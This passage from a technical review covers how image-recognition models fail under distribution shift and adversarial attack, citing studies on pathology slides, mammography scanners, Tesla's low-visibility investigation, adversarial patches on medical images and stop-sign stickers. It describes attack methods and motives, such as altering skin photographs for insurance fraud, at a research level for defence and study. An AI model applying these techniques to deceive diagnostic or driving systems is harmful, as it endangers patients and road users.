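The cause of a drop is sometimes harder to find. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in children's ultrasound images. Its performance fell sharply when the hospital ran it silently on new patients. The developers considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61 in the original data. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even though the developers had cropped and standardised them in the same way as before.

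The team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs. This improved the AUROC only slightly and left the other measures unchanged. The change in the images may therefore have caused most of the drop in performance, but the result doesn't prove this, because the model may not have used the extra inputs well.

### Slides that reveal their hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue stained to make the cells visible. Laboratories use different chemicals, procedures and scanners, so slides from different hospitals differ in colour and texture. Many AI tools for reading slides now build on a foundation model, a large network that developers train once on many slides and then adapt to particular tasks. The model converts each patch of a slide into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Patches that the model treats as similar get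 similar embeddings.

A good embedding would depend on the tissue and ignore the laboratory. In a laboratory test of ten foundation models, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how far this was true. They took 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. The robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

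R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

The best model, Virchow2, had an index of 1.2, the value it would have if the average patch had 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 25 from its own centre. The other nine models all scored below 1, so the centre had more influence than the cancer on which patches these models represented as similar. Newer versions did not always score higher, as Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and its predecessor 0.84.

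De Jong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the centre from the embedding. With Phikon-v2, it was right 99.3% of the time. A similar classifier for cancer type was right 83% of the time, although that task may be harder because some patches contain too little tissue detail to identify the cancer.

A model may be able to recognise the hospital without using it in a diagnosis. To check, the researchers examined cases where a classifier had chosen the wrong cancer type because of similar patches in its training data. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches came from the same hospital as the patch being classified, compared with the one in five expected if the hospital had no influence.

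Suppose developers train a cancer classifier on equal numbers of slides from two hospitals that stain them differently. At the first, a referral centre, 80% of the slides show cancer, and at the second 20% do. A classifier that recognises only the stain can call every slide from the first hospital cancerous and every slide from the second clear, and be right 80% of the time. It would be useless at a third hospital, but testing on held-out slides from the first two would not reveal this. Kuhn and Buettner (2025) recall in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* that chest X-ray models had a similar problem years ago, when those trained at one hospital misread pneumonia at another because staff positioned patients differently.

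Kuhn and Buettner also worked in the laboratory but, unlike De Jong and colleagues, tested their models on data from a hospital outside the sample. They trained four standard networks to find the spread of cancer in slides from four hospitals and tested them on slides from a fifth. The AUROC was 7% lower on average. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, was 22% higher. The models therefore ranked slides less accurately, and their predicted probabilities were less reliable.

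The paper mainly describes ModelAuditor, a program built on a large language model. A developer describes where a model will be used, and the program picks likely changes in the images, simulates them and reports how they affect the model's performance. For the slides, it recommended training on images with artificially varied stains, and retraining recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy.

Kuhn and Buettner also used ModelAuditor to examine a model that had done very well in a public competition to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In simulation, a modest change in brightness cut the model's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. At 0.47, it misses more than half of melanomas, although ModelAuditor's summary gave the figure as every third. On real photographs from other sources, the model's AUROC fell by over 15%. Those photographs differed from the training images in lighting, framing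 and background, so the fall cannot be attributed to lighting alone.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Evidence from the road comes mostly from crashes. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) after a Model Y with FSD switched on killed a pedestrian and three other incidents were reported. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA classes FSD as a camera-only driver assistance system, so the driver has to stay ready to take over. A degradation detection function should recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time.

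Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) reported that NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. The investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one fatal, and was looking at six more. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In several, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

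In these crashes, the vision model did not detect the obstacle, and the monitor that should have caught this did not alert the driver soon enough. Detection failures may be unavoidable in thick fog, and safety then depends on the monitor. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres a second, so a warning one second before impact is of little use to a driver who also has to work out what is wrong. Since FSD has only cameras, the monitor presumably has to judge visibility from the same impaired images as the detector.

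Tesla changed the degradation detection after the pedestrian's death. Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said at the time that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal. Jalopnik argues that radar works well in low visibility and might have prevented some of the crashes. This is plausible, but the crash reports do not show what the same cars would have done with radar, or how often radar would have made them brake unnecessarily.

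The investigation was still open in July 2026. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek, reports that NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerned an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Of the nine crashes, 快科技 counts one that caused injury, while Infostart counts two.

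The investigation is strong evidence that the failure happens in ordinary traffic, but it gives little indication of how often. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles without a full count of crashes and the number of miles driven with FSD on in glare, fog or dust. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes that some went unreported.

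A controlled test would run the same detector on the same streets in clear and bad weather and compare the miss rates. This would measure how much bad weather degrades the vision model, but it would leave out the warning and the driver's response, which were central to these crashes.

### Production lines

Public field data from factories are scarce. A manufacturer whose inspection camera has been passing cracked parts has little reason to publish the numbers, and industry has no real equivalent of hospitals' practice of running products on stored cases and reporting the results. Benchmarks partly fill the gap. MVTec AD 2, for example, includes test images of parts under changed lighting. Such a test can show whether a model tolerates a change in lighting, but not how often the light drifts in a working factory or how many bad parts reach customers as a result.

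Many inspection models, like those in the mammography cases, compare a score with a fixed threshold, so a change in scores can affect them in the same way. Suppose a model scores how far each part differs from a good one. Good parts average 10 and defective parts 17.3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the factory rejects anything above 14.7. It then rejects about 1% of good parts and catches 90% of defective ones. If an ageing lamp raises every score by 2, the line rejects about 9% of good parts, and someone will probably investigate by the end of the work shift. If the lamp instead lowers every score by 2, the model catches only about 62% of defective parts, but the line also rejects almost no good ones, so the factory's charts would appear to show an improvement in quality.

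### Cases in which accuracy held

In several of the mammography cases, the model still ranked women with cancer above women without it, but its threshold no longer worked. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested this directly on stored images in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They trained a model on images from a Hologic scanner and set its threshold on such images so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. They then ran it on images from scanners from three other makers. The AUROC stayed about the same each time, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed.

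The loss of performance varied widely between scanners. The researchers measured performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. On images from an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, the index was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 when the researchers adjusted the new scores to follow the same distribution as the old ones, without retraining the model, so most of the loss had come from the threshold. On the Siemens and GE scanners, the index was about 0.60 and 0.64, and the same adjustment hardly changed it. The shift there had traded one kind of error for the other, which would still matter to a hospital.

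Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked for Kheiron, found the same with pathology slides. Their model's AUROC held at two hospitals that were not in its training data. The slides came from Camelyon17, the public collection in which Kuhn and Buettner measured their 7% fall. The two teams trained different networks, so the loss at a new hospital evidently depends on the model as well as on the slides. Models also differed when a maker updated the software for an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of breast lumps. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that some models performed well on images from the new version and others performed poorly.

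*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven features of how a mammogram is taken, including the machine version, X-ray exposure and breast compression. These features affected the performance of both radiologists and AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

A model can also appear to drift because the people it is compared with have changed how they work. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's breast-screening system in London, they aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. By then, readers were recalling a smaller share of women without cancer than in the older data used to set the system's threshold, especially at one of the two services. This made the target harder to meet, regardless of any change in the images.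 New machines and a different mix of patients also contributed, and eight weeks of data were not enough to separate the causes.

Published cases probably overstate how often a change of equipment raises the number of alarms, because a sudden jump in recalls prompts an investigation and an uneventful upgrade rarely does. They may understate losses like the one on the Philips machine, because a screening service can find such losses only by following up the women the software cleared.

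## Adversarial vulnerability and the attacks plausible in each sector

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that the model errs. An attacker can choose a different change for each image and keep searching until the model gets that image wrong. The software upgrade in Aberdeen, by contrast, altered every image in the same way, and nobody designed it to cause errors.

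### Worst-case and average error

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. An attacker tries to increase it. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss of the model f the most:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a harmless mole with one of a melanoma, and the model would be right to change its answer. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of models by their resistance to attack, therefore use limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Two kinds of limit are common:

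- The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value. A limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.
- The ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can use it up on a few large changes or many small ones.

A threat model states this limit and what the attacker knows. The attacker has the model's weights in a white-box attack but lacks them in a black-box attack, and so often designs the latter on a substitute model, hoping it will transfer to the real one.

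A model's worst-case error can be much higher than its average error. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right whatever an attacker does within a set limit. If a model is wrong on only one in a million small variations of each test image, its average error is negligible, but its robust accuracy is zero. RobustBench (Croce et al.) ranks models in both ways. For natural corruptions of the image, it averages accuracy over types and severities, and for attacks it counts an image as correct only if no attack succeeds on it.

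### Pixels, patches and objects

An attacker can alter the image file, cover part of the picture with a visible patch, or change an object before the camera photographs it. Changes to individual pixels can be too small to see, but the attacker needs access to the file before the model processes it. The same patch can work on many different images. Changing an object, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign, requires no access to a computer, but the pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

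In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested pixel-level changes and patches on three classifiers they had built. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up skin photographs. For the black-box attacks, the team designed the changes on a separately trained model with the same architecture. As a control, they pasted in ordinary patches made from the images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class.

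| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Pixel-level attack, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel-level attack, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

On chest X-rays, the ordinary patches barely lowered accuracy but cut the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. Pasting almost anything over part of a medical image may therefore worsen a model's predictions, although the adversarial patches were far more effective.

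In the black-box tests, the substitute model had the same architecture as the target, which made the attack much easier. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this is realistic in medicine, where most successful published models adapt one of a few standard networks. A commercial product that combines the scores of several private networks would probably be harder to attack.

### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

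Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's. The developer looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible after an attack has made the loss on each image as large as possible:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of images, the training program runs an attack on every image to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. With a ten-step attack, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, because each step takes about as much as an ordinary weight update.

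Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the attack used in training, within the limit set there, but does not prove that a stronger attack would fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls it the most successful defence of its kind, but notes that researchers later broke many other defences that had seemed to work. Developers had often tested those defences with attacks that were too weak.

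AutoAttack is a standard test meant to prevent this. It runs four attacks in sequence, applying each one only to the images on which the earlier ones failed. The first two use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and they differ in how they define the loss. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where a defence has merely made the gradient useless. The tester does not have to tune any of them. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost every model.

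AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on a model's robustness, because an untried attack might fool the model on more images. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, such as models that make random choices, and invite other researchers to try attacks designed for a particular model.

In the 2021 ranking for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered images and 66.6% of attacked ones, when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. A hospital that chose one would accept more wrong diagnoses every day in return for protection against an attack that might never come. Finlayson and colleagues describe this trade-off as an ethical problem.

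### A certificate from noisy copies

Certified robustness methods prove that no change within a stated size can alter a model's answer on a given image, instead of searching for attacks. Randomized smoothing can provide such a proof for large networks. It builds a new classifier, g, from an existing one, f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common class.

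If there are two classes and the winner takes a share p of the noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations from the mean, that a share p of a normal distribution lies below. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the winning class and the runner-up.

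The proof considers the worst model that could have produced the share p, which has a flat boundary between the classes at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the winning class's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This share stays above one half, and the class keeps its majority, when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other model with the same p, a change of the same size lowers the share by no more than this, so the guarantee holds whatever the architecture of f.

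With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. Cohen and colleagues measure pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.58 is about 148 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The answer would stay the same if an attacker changed one of them by 148 steps, 1,000 of them by almost 5 steps each, or all of them by about 0.4 of a step each.

This is a small distance. Making the whole photograph one step brighter, which nobody would notice, is a change of 1.5 and lies outside the certificate. RobustBench's ℓ∞ limit for photographs of this kind allows every value to change by four steps, which can add up to a distance of 6.1. The model may still be right at those distances, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer won't change within the radius, so a wrong answer can have a large radius too.

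The program cannot calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from a sample. Even if all 100 noisy copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, still too slow on that hardware for a car's camera at 30 pictures a second. Developers can calculate certificates for a test set in advance, but those don't apply to new images from the camera.

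On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The model for the larger radius needed more noise, and its standard accuracy was 44%, compared with 67% for the other model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that later researchers enlarged the certified radii by adding adversarial training and used uneven noise to cover regions of other shapes. ℓ2 certificates are still poorly suited to stickers and slight rotations, which can change many pixel values by a large amount.

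### Ordinary processing chosen to do harm

Some attacks use only changes that hospitals make to images anyway. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "chain-of-distribution" attack built from three stages of the imaging pipeline. The first adds uneven shading like that from image acquisition. The second changes the contrast and tone, as display software does. The third shrinks and compresses the file, as happens when staff export it. For each image, a search program tries settings for seven combinations of these stages and keeps the result that pushes the model furthest towards the wrong answer. The altered image must score above a set threshold for structural similarity to the original.

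The team tested four medical vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Each test set had 100 images with disease and 100 without, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the looser similarity limit and the better search method, the accuracy of one model, Rad-CLIP, fell from 93.0% to 50.5% on brain scans and from 85.5% to 28.0% on chest X-rays.

On abdominal CT scans, another model, UniMed-CLIP, fell from 54.0% to 8.5%. This drop looks worse but is less informative, because 54% is hardly better than guessing. A model with no real information about the disease may change its answer at the slightest alteration, so a search over many alterations will nearly always find one that makes it wrong.

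Chen and colleagues also conclude that chaining the stages does more harm than any single stage. Their comparison does not establish this. The full attack takes the worst result from all seven combinations, three of which are single stages, so it would look at least as strong as any single stage even if chaining added nothing.

Compression or a contrast change counts as an attack when someone searches for the setting that most harms the model's performance on each patient's X-ray. The same altered X-ray could also come from a hospital that had changed its export software, which would be an example of distribution shift. The hospital applies one setting to every patient without looking at the model's answers, so the harm is the average over those patients. Chen and colleagues report accuracy only after a search for harmful settings, even in the tests they label "random", where the search itself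 is random. Their figures therefore do not show how often ordinary processing would cause the same errors.

The definition also requires the correct label to stay the same. A similarity score is weak evidence of that, since a small abnormality may occupy very few pixels. To confirm it, radiologists would have to read the altered images and reach the same diagnoses.

### Who would attack a medical model

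Money is probably the strongest motive for attacks in medicine. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues put medical fraud in the United States at $250 billion. Some doctors already submit billing codes for more expensive treatment than they gave, and insurers use software to catch them. If an insurer required confirmation from a melanoma classifier that a mole needed removing, a dishonest dermatologist could alter the photograph until the classifier labelled the mole as melanoma.

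The dermatologist already takes and submits the photograph, so would not need to break into any system. It would be simpler to send a picture of another patient's melanoma. Insurers could catch that fraud by checking whether the images belong to the right patient, and Finlayson and colleagues expect adversarial changes to become attractive once such checks exist. Fraudsters could also limit the fraud to borderline moles, on which experts disagree, so that a human reviewer would find nothing clearly wrong.

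An insurer could also alter images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment in a trial. Some attacks would be hard to distinguish from normal practice. Rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to change a model's answer, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

Breast screening is a less likely target. An attacker who raised healthy women's scores would send more cases to the consensus conference, where radiologists would see images that still looked normal. Lowering the scores of cancers would be more dangerous, particularly where no radiologist reads the examinations that the software classes as normal. But it is hard to see who would profit from this, and an intruder with access to a hospital's image files could do harm in simpler ways.

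Hospitals can store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken and check the file that reaches the model against it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this because it detects any later alteration. It would not detect a patch on the lens or an odd camera angle. Software that looks for suspicious images is less dependable. Chen and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Google could judge if scans were technically plausible. These models were markedly less accurate on altered scans, and models made for medicine misjudged every altered scan.

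Finlayson and colleagues do not recommend keeping vulnerable models out of hospitals until someone solves the problem, because patients would lose the benefits in the meantime. Early rules might also guard against the wrong attacks. But hospital software changes slowly, so a weakness that a hospital accepts today could remain for years.

### Road signs in the laboratory and in commercial cars

An attack on a road sign requires little access, because anyone can stick something on it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested such attacks more widely, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. All four were from brands among the 15 best-selling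 in the United States.

The team tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from cars by attaching printed patterns. They recreated three published methods and used each to design patterns on two public models, since they had no access to the cars' software. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of method, model, car and sign. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

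Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every period in which the car could detect it. If the attack works with probability x in each of m independent periods, the chances of success are:

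- hiding a real sign: x^m
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − x)^m

At x = 50% and m = 5, an attacker would hide a sign only 3% of the time but make a false one appear 97% of the time. The team did a similar calculation with rates measured at different distances. They estimated that a method with an average success rate of 56.8% per picture would hide a sign from a car on only 6.6% of approaches, even if the attacker knew the model completely.

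Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without this kind of memory resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own software probably also matter.

The low success rate is therefore reassuring about attacks that hide signs, but not about attacks that create false ones, which the team did not test on the cars. The tests also took place at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and an attack that fails in all three runs could still work fairly often.

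A vandal or saboteur has no obvious way to make money from attacking a road sign, and could cause similar danger by removing or covering it. But human drivers may still read a sign with an adversarial sticker correctly, so nobody reports it. This also gives some protection in a car with driver assistance, because an attentive driver will stop anyway. A self-driving car would need another safeguard, such as a map of stop sign locations. A false sign might make a car brake suddenly.

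### Factories and known malicious use

In manufacturing, a supplier whose customer inspects parts by camera on arrival is a more plausible attacker than an outsider, who can't easily place an object in front of a camera inside a factory. The supplier controls the surface of each part and gains if defective ones pass. To design a marking that hides defects, however, the supplier would need either a good substitute for the customer's model or many chances to see which parts it rejects. Fixed lamps and positions would make the marking easier to design, since it would have to work under only one set of conditions. The marking would not affect a later leak test or ultrasonic scan.

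An employee who wanted bad parts to pass could more easily raise the rejection threshold or switch off the pusher that removes them. Access controls and a log of changes to settings would do more against this than adversarial training.

Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described here. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found advanced adversarial attacks in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, wrote that adversarial examples had yet to have a significant impact in the real world. Both statements are seven years old, and they were weak evidence of safety even then, because an insurer that paid a claim for a borderline mole based on an invisibly altered photograph would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

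## Why the same learned features fail under shift and under attack

A new scanner and an attacker's invisible change can both make the same model fail. One explanation covers both failures: the model relies on patterns that predict the right answer in its training data but break easily. The argument has two premises:

- Networks learn patterns that go with the correct label but that a small change to the image can erase or reverse.
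- A model that is sometimes wrong on images with random noise also has errors very close to the original images, where an attacker can find them.

If this were the whole explanation, fixing one weakness should also reduce the other. Researchers can check this by training a model to resist attacks and then measuring its accuracy on shifted but unattacked images.

### Robust and nonrobust features

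*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. It uses two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scales f to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made y·f(x + δ) as small as possible on each image, using changes δ within the limit.
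- A useful feature is nonrobust if the attacker can push that average below zero.

Suppose a faint pattern covers 10,000 pixels. In one class, it brightens half of them by 0.5 steps on the 0–255 scale and darkens the other half by the same amount. In the other class, it does the reverse. Each pixel also varies randomly by about 10 steps, so nobody could see the pattern. But a network that averages all the pixels with the right signs reduces the random variation to 0.1 steps. The pattern is then five standard deviations from zero and identifies the class almost perfectly.

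An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing every pixel by one step. If the brighter and darker pixels alternate, a slight blur could erase it even without an attacker. Brightening the whole image would leave the pattern intact, so a feature that is fragile under attack can still survive some shifts.

Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using a predictive feature that people cannot see, because that feature lowers the loss as much as an equally predictive visible one.

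### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real images contain useful nonrobust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features went with the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class at random.
3. They altered the photograph very slightly, so that the classifier assigned it to the target class.
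4. They gave the altered photograph the target class as its new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and labels alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set would look like photographs with random labels, so a classifier that learned only visible features should score about 10%. The classifier trained on this set scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data. It must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

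The alterations might add faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ear, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. They also ran a version that largely avoids the problem by giving every class a fixed target, so that all dogs, for example, might become "cats". Visible features then predict the wrong class. A classifier that relied on them would do worse than chance on the real test, but the new classifier scored 43.7%.

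The experiment also helps explain why attacks designed on one model work on another, as they did on the medical classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues tested. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks designed on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures, which suggests that those architectures and the ResNet-50 use similar fragile features.

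Nonrobust features are not the only cause of adversarial errors. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that do not exploit these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of one set of weights. Such a bug need not be connected to the training data, so there is no reason to expect a new scanner to trigger it.

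### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The tasks cover tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT scans and breast ultrasound. They gave each image a random target class and changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a common class does not dominate.

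Networks trained only on nonrobust features scored 59.2% on PathMNIST (tissue slides), where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing would give 50%. They also scored well above chance on the other three tasks.

The team then used adversarial training to discourage the same features. They tested the resulting models on unaltered images, on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and changed contrast, and against AutoAttack. The table gives the results for the tissue slides and the retinal scans.

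| Balanced accuracy | Tissue slides | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary training, corrupted images | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training, corrupted images | 45.8% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 57.5% | 59.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 10 to 12 points and raised it on corrupted images by 21 to 33 points. Models trained normally had almost zero accuracy under attack. Discouraging fragile features helped against both attacks and corruptions, which fits the idea that the two kinds of failure have a common cause. Models trained only on nonrobust features also mostly lost accuracy under corruption, as a common cause would predict.

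Even so, the adversarially trained model for tissue slides was less accurate on corrupted images than under attack. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps, while heavy blur or a change in contrast can change many values by much more. A model's accuracy under attack is therefore not a lower bound on its accuracy under natural changes.

The chest X-rays were an exception. On corrupted X-rays, adversarial training did not give the best accuracy, and the model trained only on nonrobust features still performed well. Those features evidently remained useful under most of the corruptions, even though they were fragile under attack.

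The study has other limits. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, while a mammogram of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels has nearly 6,000 times as many. The corruptions were synthetic, and the team tested only one type of network. They also did not train the ordinary models on corrupted images, which might have closed much of the gap with less loss of accuracy.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The second premise concerns the distance from an image to the boundary between right and wrong answers. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values of a correctly classified image x₀. Suppose that this boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from x₀.

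Noise causes an error only if it carries the image across the boundary, so the only part of it that matters is the part at right angles to the boundary. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The chance that it exceeds d is the error rate in noise, μ:

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate μ of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away. With p = 1 − μ, the smoothing certificate uses the same formula to give a guaranteed minimum distance.

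The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squares that average σ² each, so its typical length is σ√n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 and √n ≈ 388. A typical noisy copy is therefore 388σ from the original, about 167 times as far as the nearest error, which is 2.33σ away.

Noise with σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 changes a typical pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. The nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. An attacker could cover that distance by changing every value by about 0.15 of a step, if the file format could store such small changes. Random noise rarely causes the error because almost all of it moves the image along the boundary.

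Improving the model's accuracy in noise moves the boundary only slowly. If the error rate falls 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the boundary grows from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. This only roughly doubles the change an attacker needs to make.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained model differed most, and its nearest errors were somewhat further away than predicted.

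The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for a boundary of any shape. If a model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The result does not extend to the clean image, which could in principle have no errors nearby even if most of its noisy copies do.

A model that resists attack can still be vulnerable to noise. One adversarially trained model for handwritten digits had learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, so small changes had no effect. With noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model.

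Errors under attack also differ from ordinary errors on unaltered images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary errors lay near the true boundary between the classes, on images that people also found difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When the attacker could use only images that the task might produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Most adversarial errors therefore occurred on images outside the training distribution, as errors under covariate shift often do.

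### Fine detail and broad shading

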